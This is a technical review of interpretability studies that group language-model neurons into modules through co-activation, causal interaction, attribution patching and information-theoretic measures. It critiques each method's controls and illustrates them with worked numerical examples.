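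The researchers ran ICA on 100 texts each of news, Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code to obtain 10 template networks. They then ran ICA on further texts one at a time and counted the networks that resembled a template. To compare two networks, they divided the number of units the networks shared by the number in at least one of them, and treated a score above 0.2 as a match. Two networks of 30 units therefore match if they share at least 11. This is a loose standard, but two random sets of 30 units in GPT-2 would share only 0.1 units on average.

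Across all templates and text types, GPT-2 has 2,716 matches in total, Qwen2.5-3B has 648 and ChatGLM3-6B has 19. Liu and colleagues note that template-like networks become harder to find as models grow. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so 10 components are too few and a short text provides too little data to separate more. They don't conclude that larger models have fewer networks.

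That explanation is plausible but untested, and the three models differ in family and training data as well as size. The number of units also rises from model to model while the number of components stays at 10, which could reduce the matches even if the networks were organised in the same way. A fairer test would use one family and vary the number of components and the length of the texts.

Liu and colleagues also masked the networks to see whether the models depended on them. GPT-2, fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic, was 86.1% accurate before masking. Masking the 36 units of one network reduced accuracy to 57.5%, and masking the 21 units of another reduced it to 66.4%. But accuracy was still 84.7% when they masked the largest network, which has 72 units. Masking all ten networks, which together contain less than 2% of the units, reduced accuracy to 55.6%, whereas masking a random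 15% of the units reduced it only to 84.9%.

The other two models were prompted without fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues masked ten networks in Qwen2.5-3B, its score on the news task fell from 71.9% to zero. Guessing would score higher, so masking had probably damaged text generation in general and left the model unable to produce usable answers. The drop therefore doesn't show that any of the networks had a specific function.

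The comparison with a random mask in GPT-2 shows that the selected units are unusually important, but not that they are important as a group. In many transformers, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest, and ICA may be selecting those coordinates. A better control would mask units from different networks that have similarly large activations.

When GPT-2 kept only the 1,281 units in 256 networks, about 14% of the total, its news accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as the full model's. When it kept only the 86 units in 10 networks, its accuracy was 68.5%.

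A follow-up study, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), came closer to actual neurons by recording the two signals that a gated MLP multiplies together. It used spatial ICA, which looks for patterns that are independent across neurons instead of across tokens, so each network here is a row of S. A 7-billion-parameter model has too many neurons to analyze at once, so the study analyzed each layer separately and could not find networks that span layers.

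They extracted 128 networks at a time from many batches of text, kept every neuron that appeared in a network, and removed 20% of Vicuna-7B. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 11.3 to 16.4. With FLAP, which scores the importance of units by how much their activity fluctuates, it rose to 16.7 under the same conditions. This small difference is weak evidence that preserving networks matters more than preserving individually important neurons.

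The same research group later compared networks between models in *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026). They extracted 64 networks from each model, this time from the outputs of whole transformer blocks. For each network, they averaged the activity of its units at every token, then correlated these averages for all 4,096 pairs of networks between two models. The highest correlation was 0.54 between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, 0.46 between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 0.17 to 0.38 between Qwen2.5-7B and models from other families.

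At least one network therefore behaves similarly in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The scores give only the best match, so they don't show how many of the other 63 networks have counterparts. The highest of 4,096 correlations can also be well above zero by chance, and a shuffled baseline would show how far above.

### Sorting neurons and texts together

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides neurons and texts into groups at the same time, using a method called ULCMOD. Each module pairs a set of neurons inside the MLP, which can come from different layers, with a set of texts that activate them strongly. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module.

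For each neuron, they averaged the absolute activation over the tokens of a text. They then rescaled these averages so that neurons with large activations would not dominate. If module k has neurons Uₖ and texts Sₖ, the method maximises

L = ξ × B

where ξ is the average rescaled activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module. Maximising ξ alone tends to produce one huge module and several tiny ones. The factor B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, counted in neuron–text pairs:

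B = K / Σₖ [ 1 / (|Uₖ||Sₖ|) ]

For two modules of 50 pairs each, B is 50. For modules of 1 and 99 pairs, it is only about 2.

The search algorithm, IterD, starts from a simple clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. Like Louvain, it can stop at a division that no single move improves, even if a better division exists.

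Yu and colleagues ran IterD on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 7,000 texts from seven categories, such as mathematics, coding and translation. With 10 modules in the largest model, IterD reached an L of 25.2 million, compared with 16.9 million for the best standard clustering method. Some advantage was to be expected, because the other methods don't optimise L.

Yu and colleagues ran a more independent test on 1,400 new texts. They averaged each text's activation in every module and trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category from those averages. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the best of the other clusterings and about 14% for guessing. The modules therefore contain a lot of information about the type of text, but only slightly more than ordinary clusters do.

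The results also show that an objective can produce a false trend with model size. With 10 modules, L rises from 12.0 to 20.8 to 25.2 million across the three models, but B counts neuron–text pairs, so it grows with the number of neurons. The activation part, ξ, shows no steady trend, with values of 0.71, 0.78 and 0.70.

Yu and colleagues labelled the modules by asking a language model what their most activating texts had in common, so the labels describe what activates the neurons, not what the neurons do. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a large programming module at K = 10 split into narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging, at K = 20. The large module's neurons were most concentrated in layer 23 of 36, while those of an information retrieval module were most concentrated in the first layers. Other labels described the form of the input, such as short direct queries or text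 in languages other than English.

Averaging over a whole text also discards which token each neuron activated on. Two neurons that respond to different words in every football report can be in the same module even if they never activate on the same token. This would let the method find the "athlete" group from the first section, which a token-level correlation would miss because the group's neurons respond to different kinds of athlete.

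### Graph probing and hubs

Correlation graphs can also be useful without being divided into groups. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern of correlations reveals how well a model is predicting a text. The units they call neurons are the coordinates of the hidden state, 768 per layer in GPT-2 and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. As with other residual-stream coordinates, the correlations between them depend on the choice of axes.

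For every text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, they calculated the correlation between each pair of units in a layer, which gave one graph per text. They then trained a probe, a small prediction model, to estimate the language model's perplexity on that text from the graph. They used about 10,000 texts per model and kept a fifth of them for testing.

| Model | R² from activations | R² from correlations |
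|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.91 |

R² is the share of the variation in perplexity that a probe accounts for, and the table gives the higher R² of two probes in each case. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of edges, R² was still above 0.6. They used sparse graphs to extend the method to models of up to 14 billion parameters, where the best R² was just over 0.91.

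The graph is clearly informative about perplexity, but the comparison with activations is uneven. For GPT-2, a graph has about 590,000 entries, while the activation vector has only 768. The graph also summarises how activations vary over the text, which a single vector cannot do. The text may explain part of the result, because repetitive passages are easy to predict and probably also produce repetitive activations, which change the correlations. A probe given simple text statistics, such as how often words repeat, would show how much the graph adds.

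Zheng and colleagues also looked for hubs, the units with the strongest connections overall. In Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, they averaged the graphs over all texts and selected the top 50 hubs. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every text. Most of the correlation pattern was common to all texts, whatever their subject. In the 0.5B model, the average graphs for ten academic subjects correlated above 0.9 with one another, and those for mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98.

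To test whether hubs matter, they set 1% of the units in a middle layer to zero and gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. That is about 9 units in the smallest model and 51 in the largest. Removing random units reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the most active units reduced it by at least 20%, and removing hubs did more damage at every size:

| Qwen2.5 model | Drop in accuracy without hubs |
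|---|---|
| 0.5B | 45.4% |
| 1.5B | 57.5% |
| 3B | 61.6% |
| 7B | 66.6% |
| 14B | 69.8% |

Larger models may have lost more accuracy because they started with higher scores, rather than because they depend more on their hubs. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses is right 25% of the time. The paper doesn't specify whether the drops are relative or in percentage points. If they are relative and every model fell to 25%, the original accuracies would have been about 46%, 59%, 65%, 75% and 83%, which are plausible for models of these sizes. Removing the hubs would then have reduced all five models to guessing.

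Comparing against the most active units makes this a stronger test than using a random mask alone. It shows that a unit's correlations help identify whether it is important, beyond what the size of its activations indicates. It doesn't show that the correlations make the unit important, because zeroing a unit removes its direct contribution as well as any effect it has through other units. Zheng and colleagues have not yet determined whether their graphs are modular.

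### Modules of learned features

Co-activation can group learned features too. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and sparse autoencoders trained on its residual stream. They gave it prompts such as a request for the capital of China, and built a separate graph for each prompt:

1. In each layer, keep the features that are among the five most active at any token.
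2. Connect two features in neighbouring layers if their correlation over the prompt's tokens exceeds 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active at more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, since they are too general.
4. Treat each connected piece of the remaining graph as a module.

Two features can easily reach a correlation of 0.9. In a short prompt, two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a property present in one layer usually persists in the next. Some modules may therefore consist of a single feature repeated across layers rather than several different features.

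The interventions are more convincing. Deng and colleagues removed the module for one country, amplified the module for another, and checked whether the model answered as if the prompt had named the second country. They did the same with relations, for example replacing "capital" with "language", and with a country and a relation together. The test prompts were worded differently from those used to find the modules.

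| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The modules control answers about countries reliably but verb transformations poorly. Deng and colleagues selected them by their effects as well as by co-activation. For the country task, they ablated candidate modules and kept those that changed the answers in the expected way. For the other two tasks, they combined several modules with large effects.

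### The problem of shared inputs

Neurons can be correlated just because they respond to the same property of the text. Suppose 10% of a collection is in French, and two neurons are each on at half of the French tokens, independently of each other, and never on at other tokens. Over the whole collection, each is on at 5% of tokens and both are on at 2.5%, ten times the rate expected for independent neurons. Their correlation is 0.47 and their mutual information is 0.07 bits. Both values come entirely from the difference between French and other text, and are zero when measured on French text alone.

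A researcher can test for this by repeating the measurement within one language or topic. Shuffling tokens over the whole collection doesn't help, because it removes the shared response to French along with every other relationship between the neurons. The problem is most serious for ULCMOD, which groups neurons because the same texts activate them. Yu and colleagues report no ablations and no comparisons with shuffled activations or untrained networks, so their modules could consist entirely of neurons with similar inputs and unrelated effects.

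An older study, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), used two controls that narrow the possibilities. It examined T5, an ordinary transformer, and Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. To get comparable groups in T5, the researchers divided the neurons of each MLP into 16 sets, also called experts, based on correlations between neurons. This did not change how T5 worked.

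They tested how well each neuron's activation predicted the answer to 576 yes-or-no questions about word meanings, facts and language tasks. For each question they marked the top 1% of neurons in a layer. An expert counted as functional if it contained significantly more marked neurons than chance would give. They repeated the count with neurons assigned to groups at random, and with an untrained T5. The table gives the share of groups that were functional:

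| Type of question | Untrained, random groups | Trained, random groups | Trained, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 1.6% | 25.2% | 33.8% |
| Facts | 0.1% | 6.1% | 21.4% |
| Language tasks | 0.1% | 0.7% | 12.0% |

Even random groups in the trained model often passed the test for word meanings. The same neurons tend to be good at several related questions, which violates the test's assumption that the marked neurons are independent. Without the comparison to random groups, much of the 33.8% would have looked like evidence for the grouping. The gap between experts and random groups is much clearer for facts and tasks.

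Zhang and colleagues also followed the groups through training. The ranking of experts by how well they predicted each answer became fairly stable after about 15% of the training steps, while the ranking of individual neurons stabilised only after about 75%. Averages over many neurons are steadier than single neurons, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because random groups also stabilised later than experts.

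These controls show that training creates the groups and that they are not arbitrary. But the neurons in a group may be active together only because training made them respond to the same inputs. Zhang and colleagues' perturbation experiment is more relevant to that question. They added noise to the top 10% of experts in T5's last four layers, about 3% of all experts, and accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons in those layers, adding noise to whole experts reduced accuracy more than adding it to the same number of neurons chosen for their individual scores.

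They concluded that neurons within an expert cooperate. Another explanation is that a neuron's score does not reliably indicate its effect, because a neuron can predict an answer without influencing the output. Testing for cooperation requires measuring the causal interaction between the neurons.

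## Grouping neurons by their joint effect on the output

A measured causal interaction depends on which output researchers choose and on what they put in place of the missing activations.

### Measuring causal interaction

Let v(S) be the drop in a chosen output after ablating the set of neurons S. The interaction formula from the first section then becomes

interaction(i,j) = v(i,j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none)

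The last term is zero when v is the drop in output, because removing no neurons causes no drop. If v is the output itself, the term matters and the interaction has the opposite sign.

Suppose a model is completing "The keys on the table", and its logit for "are" is 3 higher than its logit for "is". (A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.) Neurons A and B both detect the plural subject, and later layers need only one of them. Removing either neuron alone leaves the margin at 3 because the other still carries the signal, but removing both reduces it to zero. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters. The table compares these backup neurons with two other pairs that also have a joint effect of 3.

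| Relationship | v(A) | v(B) | v(A,B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups: either neuron is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Partners: both neurons are necessary | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Independent contributions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The interaction can depend on which output is measured. Suppose "are" and "is" are the only possible words, and two neurons each add 2 to the margin of "are" over "is", for a total of 4. Their contributions to the margin add up, so the interaction is zero. But the probability of "are" is 98% with both neurons, 88% with one and 50% with neither. Measured in probability, v is 10 points for each neuron and 48 for both, so the interaction is 28 points and the same neurons look like backups for each other.

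Measuring every pair also takes a lot of computation. A layer with 14,000 neurons has about 98 million pairs, and each pair needs its own run of the model on every prompt. Studies of large models therefore approximate the interactions, or score neurons individually and look for sets that matter for the same tasks.

### Neurons as players in a game

*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons with a method from game theory. In a hedonic game, players form groups called coalitions, and each player's preference depends only on who else is in its coalition. Here the players are the neurons of one MLP layer, and a neuron's preference is a score calculated from its interactions with the other members.

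They calculated the pairwise scores in two ways. One multiplies the correlation between two neurons' activations by a factor that is larger when their output weights point in different directions. This is a form of co-activation and involves no ablation. The other is the causal interaction:

φ(i,j) = average of [ ℓ − ℓ₋ᵢ − ℓ₋ⱼ + ℓ₋ᵢⱼ ]

where ℓ is the output with all neurons intact and the subscripts show which neurons are missing. To avoid running every pair, they approximated φ from second derivatives, which describe how the effect of changing one activation depends on the other.

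Because ℓ is the output rather than the drop in output, φ is 3 for the partners in the table and −3 for the backups. A positive φ therefore means that neurons depend on each other, which Chowdhury and colleagues call synergy, though it differs from synergy in information theory. They also say a positive value means that removing the neurons together has a more than additive effect, but that describes backups. The main text of an earlier version, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), also titled *Hedonic Neurons*, gives φ the opposite sign, which would make the method group backups instead of partners. The synergy results in its appendix use the 2026 sign, and the coalitions score well on them, so the experiments probably used that sign too.

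### Stable coalitions

A division into coalitions is stable if no other group would give every one of its members a higher score than it has now. Suppose four neurons have these pairwise scores: 5 for neurons 1 and 2, 4 for neurons 2 and 3, 3 for neurons 3 and 4, and 0 for every other pair. A neuron's score in a group is its highest pairwise score with any other member. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 is stable. Neuron 3 would score higher with neuron 2 (4 instead of 3), but neuron 2 would score lower (4 instead of 5). Pairing 2 with 3 and 1 with 4 is unstable, because neurons 1 and 2 would both score higher together.

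With thousands of neurons, there are far too many possible groups to check. The PAC-Top-Cover algorithm works from a random sample (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"):

1. Draw many random groups of 2 to 10 neurons.
2. For each neuron, find the sampled group in which its average φ with its three best partners is highest.
3. Draw an arrow from the neuron to each of those partners.
4. Look for a set of neurons in which the arrows lead from every member to every other, directly or through other members, and no arrow leads out. Make this set a coalition.
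5. Remove its members and repeat with the remaining neurons.

In the four-neuron example, when each neuron has one best partner and there are enough samples, the arrows run from 1 to 2, 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3. Neurons 1 and 2 form the only closed set, so they become a coalition. Neurons 3 and 4 then form the next coalition.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee of approximate stability, provided it samples enough groups. With the settings Chowdhury and colleagues chose, there should be at least a 90% chance that no more than 10% of randomly drawn groups would upset the division. This guarantee is weak because a few neurons drawn at random from thousands will rarely include strong partners. The earlier version requires on the order of n² log(n/δ)/ε groups, where n is the number of neurons and ε and δ are both 0.1 here. For 14,000 neurons that is about 23 billion groups, but Chowdhury and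 colleagues drew 800,000 at a time. Those groups contain about 15 million pairs, or at most 15% of the pairs in the layer, so the algorithm can miss many of a neuron's best partners.

### What the coalition experiments found

Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B to read a search query and a passage and output a single number. Depending on the task, the number was the share of query words in the passage, their average frequency or the passage's relevance. They trained only the MLPs in layers 7 to 14, using LoRA, a method that adds a small trainable update to the existing weights. They ablated a neuron by restoring its original weights, so the interactions involve only what fine-tuning added to each neuron.

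The table shows relevance results for the three models. The middle column gives the drop in ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ablating a single group. The synergy values come from the appendix of the 2025 version.

| Grouping method | Drop in ranking quality | Average pairwise synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of matching sizes | 0.01 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| K-means on average activations | 0.03 to 0.04 | −0.19 to −0.13 |
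| Hierarchical clustering | 0.04 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| Coalitions from correlations and weights | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Coalitions from ablation | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.14 |

Fine-tuning raised ranking quality from 0.18 to about 0.75, so ablating one coalition removed a quarter or more of the gain. Random groups of the same sizes had almost no effect, so group size alone doesn't explain this. But each layer has about 500 coalitions of two or more neurons. If a typical one mattered this much, their effects would add up to far more than the gain from fine-tuning. Either the effects overlap heavily or the figures describe unusually important coalitions.

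The drops also don't show that the neurons in a group cooperate. The approximation for φ multiplies by how much fine-tuning changed each neuron's activation, so neurons whose activations changed a lot get higher scores. The method could be putting individually important neurons in the same groups, while k-means spreads them over many clusters. A useful control would be groups of the same sizes made from the neurons with the largest individual effects.

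The ablation-based coalitions are expected to have high synergy because the algorithm selects for it. Their reported advantage of 0.29 is over k-means clusters, and their average advantage over random groups is only about 0.13. The negative synergy of the k-means clusters is more informative. It suggests that neurons with similar activity tend to duplicate one another's effects, so grouping by co-activation may produce groups of redundant neurons instead of groups with strong joint effects.

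This conclusion depends on what the synergy scores measure, and the published definition raises a problem. The output ℓ is not the model's final answer. It comes from applying the weights of the final output layer to the residual stream immediately after the MLP under study. Neurons in the same layer don't feed into one another, and their contributions to the residual stream add up, so

ℓ = constant + c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …

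where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and cᵢ is a fixed weight. Ablating neuron i then has the same effect whether or not neuron j is intact, and every interaction is exactly zero. The reported values are not zero, so the calculation presumably includes a nonlinear step that the formula omits. One candidate is normalisation, which rescales the whole vector according to its size. In that case, two neurons could interact just because both affect the size of the vector, without taking part in any common computation.

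Chowdhury and colleagues also matched coalitions between neighbouring layers using the weights that connect them. Between 47% and 78% of coalitions had no counterpart in the next layer, and at most 12% persisted. They call this analysis exploratory because the residual stream lets a neuron affect every later layer, not only the next one.

### What pairwise interactions miss

Suppose three neurons back one another up, and any one of them is enough to keep the margin between "are" and "is" at 3. Removing one neuron or any two has no effect, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. Only removing all three reveals the effect. A complete description needs further terms:

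v(1,2,3) = separate effects + pairwise interactions + three-way interaction

The first two sums are zero, so the three-way interaction is 3. Larger groups also need terms for every set of four, five or more neurons. A layer with 14,000 neurons has about 460 billion sets of three. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out interactions among more than two neurons.

Averaging over inputs can hide pairwise interactions as well. If two neurons are partners on French text and backups on code, φ can average to zero even though they interact strongly on both. The sign of φ also depends on whether the neurons raise or lower the output. Partners that jointly lower a passage's relevance score get a negative φ, as if they were backups.

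### Attribution patching and shared neurons

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) grouped neurons by the tasks they matter for. The study tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these domains with a different network in the human brain.

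Every task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Attribution patching estimates what would happen if a neuron had its activation from the alternative prompt:

attribution of neuron i = (original activation − alternative activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.4, its attribution is 0.6. Replacing the 2 with 0.5 should reduce the preference for "are" by about 0.6. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score every neuron. In Qwen2.5-72B, ablating neurons individually would take about 2.4 million runs for each prompt.

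For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution, or between 1,311 and 2,523, depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both, divided by the number selected for at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two tasks with 2,000 selected neurons each, these overlaps correspond to about 460 and 120 shared neurons. Two random selections of that size would share about two, so even tasks from different domains share many more important neurons than expected by chance.

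They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model performed another task, replacing their activations with those from the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain (points) | Accuracy drop in other domains (points) |
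|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The ablation result is statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. The overall pattern appeared in all six models, but the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap did not rise steadily with size. The ratio was 3.5 in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 in one of the 32-billion-parameter models, and 4.3 in the largest model.

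Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks by overlap and compared the clusters with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The index was 0.78, although they had set the number of clusters to four in advance. Clustering by the similarity of the prompts' wording and meaning gave at most 0.39, so the text of the prompts explains some of the pattern but not all of it.

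Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template with two solved examples, so the neurons they share may partly respond to the template. Running all 46 tasks in several prompt formats would test this.

A comparison with GPT-2 tests whether the prompts alone create the domains. GPT-2 could do the language tasks but scored well below chance on the reasoning tasks. Its ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was 2.7, and fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the full pattern appears only in models that can solve the problems. That is plausible, but GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than the other models, and it lacks their instruction training.

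### Sensitivity to thresholds and ablation methods

The separation between domains is sharpest among the highest-scoring neurons. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them fell from 4.3 to 1.4. At 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, so the four domains are not separate parts of the network. Larger selections overlap more by chance, but Han and colleagues also expect them to include more neurons that many tasks share.

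They also repeated the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B with other replacement activations. The table gives the average accuracy drop within each domain, in points.

| Replacement activation | Language | Formal | Physical | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the alternative prompt | 19.6 | 32.9 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| Neuron's average | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

The drop within a domain was larger than the drop in other domains for every method. But activations from the alternative prompt both remove the correct information and push the model towards the wrong answer. The results from replacing activations with averages or zeros show that the model can often manage without the correct information from these neurons, so the large drops in the main experiment don't mean that the neurons are indispensable.

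Attribution patching can also miss backup neurons. In the example with "are" and "is", a small change to A has no effect while B is active, and vice versa. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so are both attributions. Second derivatives at the same point are also zero, so the approximation in *Hedonic Neurons* has the same weakness. Both methods are least reliable for neurons whose importance appears only when they are ablated together.

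### Communities of weight modules

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) uses much larger units called modules, each of which is a whole weight matrix. Each layer has four modules in its attention step and three in its MLP. The study covers Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, three related models of about 7 billion parameters each.

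They linked modules to skills through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions:

1. They had ChatGPT 3.5 list the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each set, such as planning or working memory.
2. For each set, they pruned the model, removing the weights with the smallest estimated effect on its performance.
3. They scored each module by the share of its weights that survived, and reduced the score if pruning had changed the model's accuracy.
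4. They multiplied this score by the number of questions that needed a skill, and added the results over all the sets to link the module to the skill.

The link between two modules k and l then adds up the products of their links to each skill s:

P(k,l) = Σₛ B(s,k) B(s,l)

Here B(s,k) is the link between skill s and module k. Two modules are strongly linked if both keep many of their weights when the model is pruned for the same skills. A strong link doesn't show that removing one module changes the effect of removing the other. Two modules that keep most of their weights for every set of questions will be strongly linked even if they have nothing specific in common.

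Bhandari and colleagues divided the modules into communities with the Louvain method, the algorithm used earlier for co-activation graphs. The communities differed in their mix of skills. But when the researchers grouped the skills by shared modules, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory or social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08.

This result may differ from the 0.78 that Han and colleagues found because they studied whole weight matrices rather than neurons. In the newer study, the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. An MLP weight matrix contains weights for every neuron in its layer, so a study of whole matrices cannot separate domains that use different neurons in the same layer. The skill labels could also be inaccurate, since they came from an older language model.

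Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the communities were useful by fine-tuning the models on questions that matched a community's skills. They updated only that community, an equal number of random modules, or all modules. Training the matching community changed the weights most but didn't clearly improve accuracy more than training random modules. Training all modules gave the highest accuracy. The communities therefore didn't identify the best places to improve a skill. A skill could still depend on certain modules, because fine-tuning may improve it by changing other parts of the model. Ablating each community and testing all the skills would test for this dependence more directly.

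### Comparing the three approaches

| | Chowdhury and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why two units are in the same group | Estimated joint effect differs from the sum of separate effects | Both have high attribution on the same tasks | Both keep many weights when pruned for the same skills |
| What replaces the missing part | The neuron's weights before fine-tuning | Activations from an alternative prompt | Nothing, because pruning deletes the weights |
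| Main cost | Scores for pairs of neurons | One set of scores per prompt pair | One pruned model per set of questions |
| Main dependence on the task | One fine-tuned output at a time | 46 tasks in four chosen domains | 174 question sets and their skill labels |

Only Chowdhury and colleagues define groups by causal interaction, but their published formula doesn't explain how neurons in one layer could interact. Grouping the neurons took 280 minutes on four high-end chips with the ablation-based scores and 90 minutes with the correlation-based ones. Han and colleagues have stronger evidence that certain sets of neurons affect some tasks more than others, because they ablated the sets and tested other tasks. But they didn't compare the effect of removing a set with the separate effects of removing its members, so the effects of two neurons in the same set could simply be additive, with no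 interaction between them.

Combining the approaches would make it practical to measure joint effects directly on small tasks. Arora, Wu and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice of verb form. Those neurons form about 19,900 pairs, few enough to ablate each pair and measure its effect on the model's output. The shortlist of neurons to test would need to include those with similar activations or output weights as well as those with high attribution, because it might otherwise omit backup neurons.

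## Redundancy and synergy within groups

The mutual information between two neurons doesn't show whether they carry the same information about a third variable, such as a property of the text, or whether each supplies a piece that is useless without the other. Telling these cases apart requires a measure that covers three or more variables.

### Information that only a pair provides

Suppose neuron A is on when a sentence's subject is plural and neuron B is on when its verb is plural. In a set of test sentences, half the subjects and half the verbs are plural, independently of each other, so half the sentences contain an agreement error such as "the keys is".

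| A (plural subject) | B (plural verb) | Agreement error |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | no |
| off | on | yes |
| on | off | yes |
| on | on | no |

An error occurs when exactly one of neurons A and B is on (the exclusive-or pattern), and all four on/off combinations are equally common. Knowing whether A is on doesn't help predict whether B is, so the neurons share no information. Neither neuron alone carries any information about errors, because the chance of an error is one half whether that neuron is on or off. Together they determine whether an error occurs, which gives 1 bit of synergy.

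Grouping methods that start from pairs miss this pattern. If a third neuron is on exactly when there is an error, the mutual information is zero for all three pairs. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) shows this with the same example. A co-activation graph would therefore have no edges between the three neurons.

How much information A and B share depends on the text. Suppose only 1% of sentences contain errors, half of the subjects are still plural, and errors are equally common with singular and plural subjects. A and B now nearly always match, so they share 0.92 bits. Each alone still carries no information about errors, but together they carry all 0.08 bits available. Two neurons can therefore share most of their information without carrying redundant information about a particular target.

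Synergy also differs from causal interaction. Suppose two independent neurons are each on half the time, and each adds 1 to an output when it is on. Their effects simply add, so their interaction is zero. The output is 0, 1 or 2 and has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Each neuron alone provides 0.5 bits of information about the output, and the two together provide all 1.5, so at least 0.5 bits come only from the pair. Addition therefore produces synergy in the information-theoretic sense, although the scores that Chowdhury and colleagues call synergy would be zero here.

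### Measures for a whole group

Total correlation extends mutual information to any number of variables:

TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

It is zero when all the variables are independent, and for two variables it equals their mutual information. Dual total correlation starts from the joint entropy and subtracts the uncertainty that remains about each variable when all the others are known:

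DTC = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σᵢ H(Xᵢ | all the others)

According to *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* (2020), Watanabe introduced the first measure in 1960 and Han the second in 1978. O-information is the difference between them:

Ω = TC − DTC

*Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) uses it to distinguish groups whose members hold copies of the same information from groups with patterns that appear only when the members are considered together. The table gives the values in bits for three on/off neurons.

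| Group | TC | DTC | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Three copies | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies and an unrelated neuron | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The value is negative when synergy predominates and positive when redundancy does, as *Quantifying high-order interdependencies on individual patterns via the local O-information* (2021) explains. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) derives from the formula above that the value is always zero for two variables.

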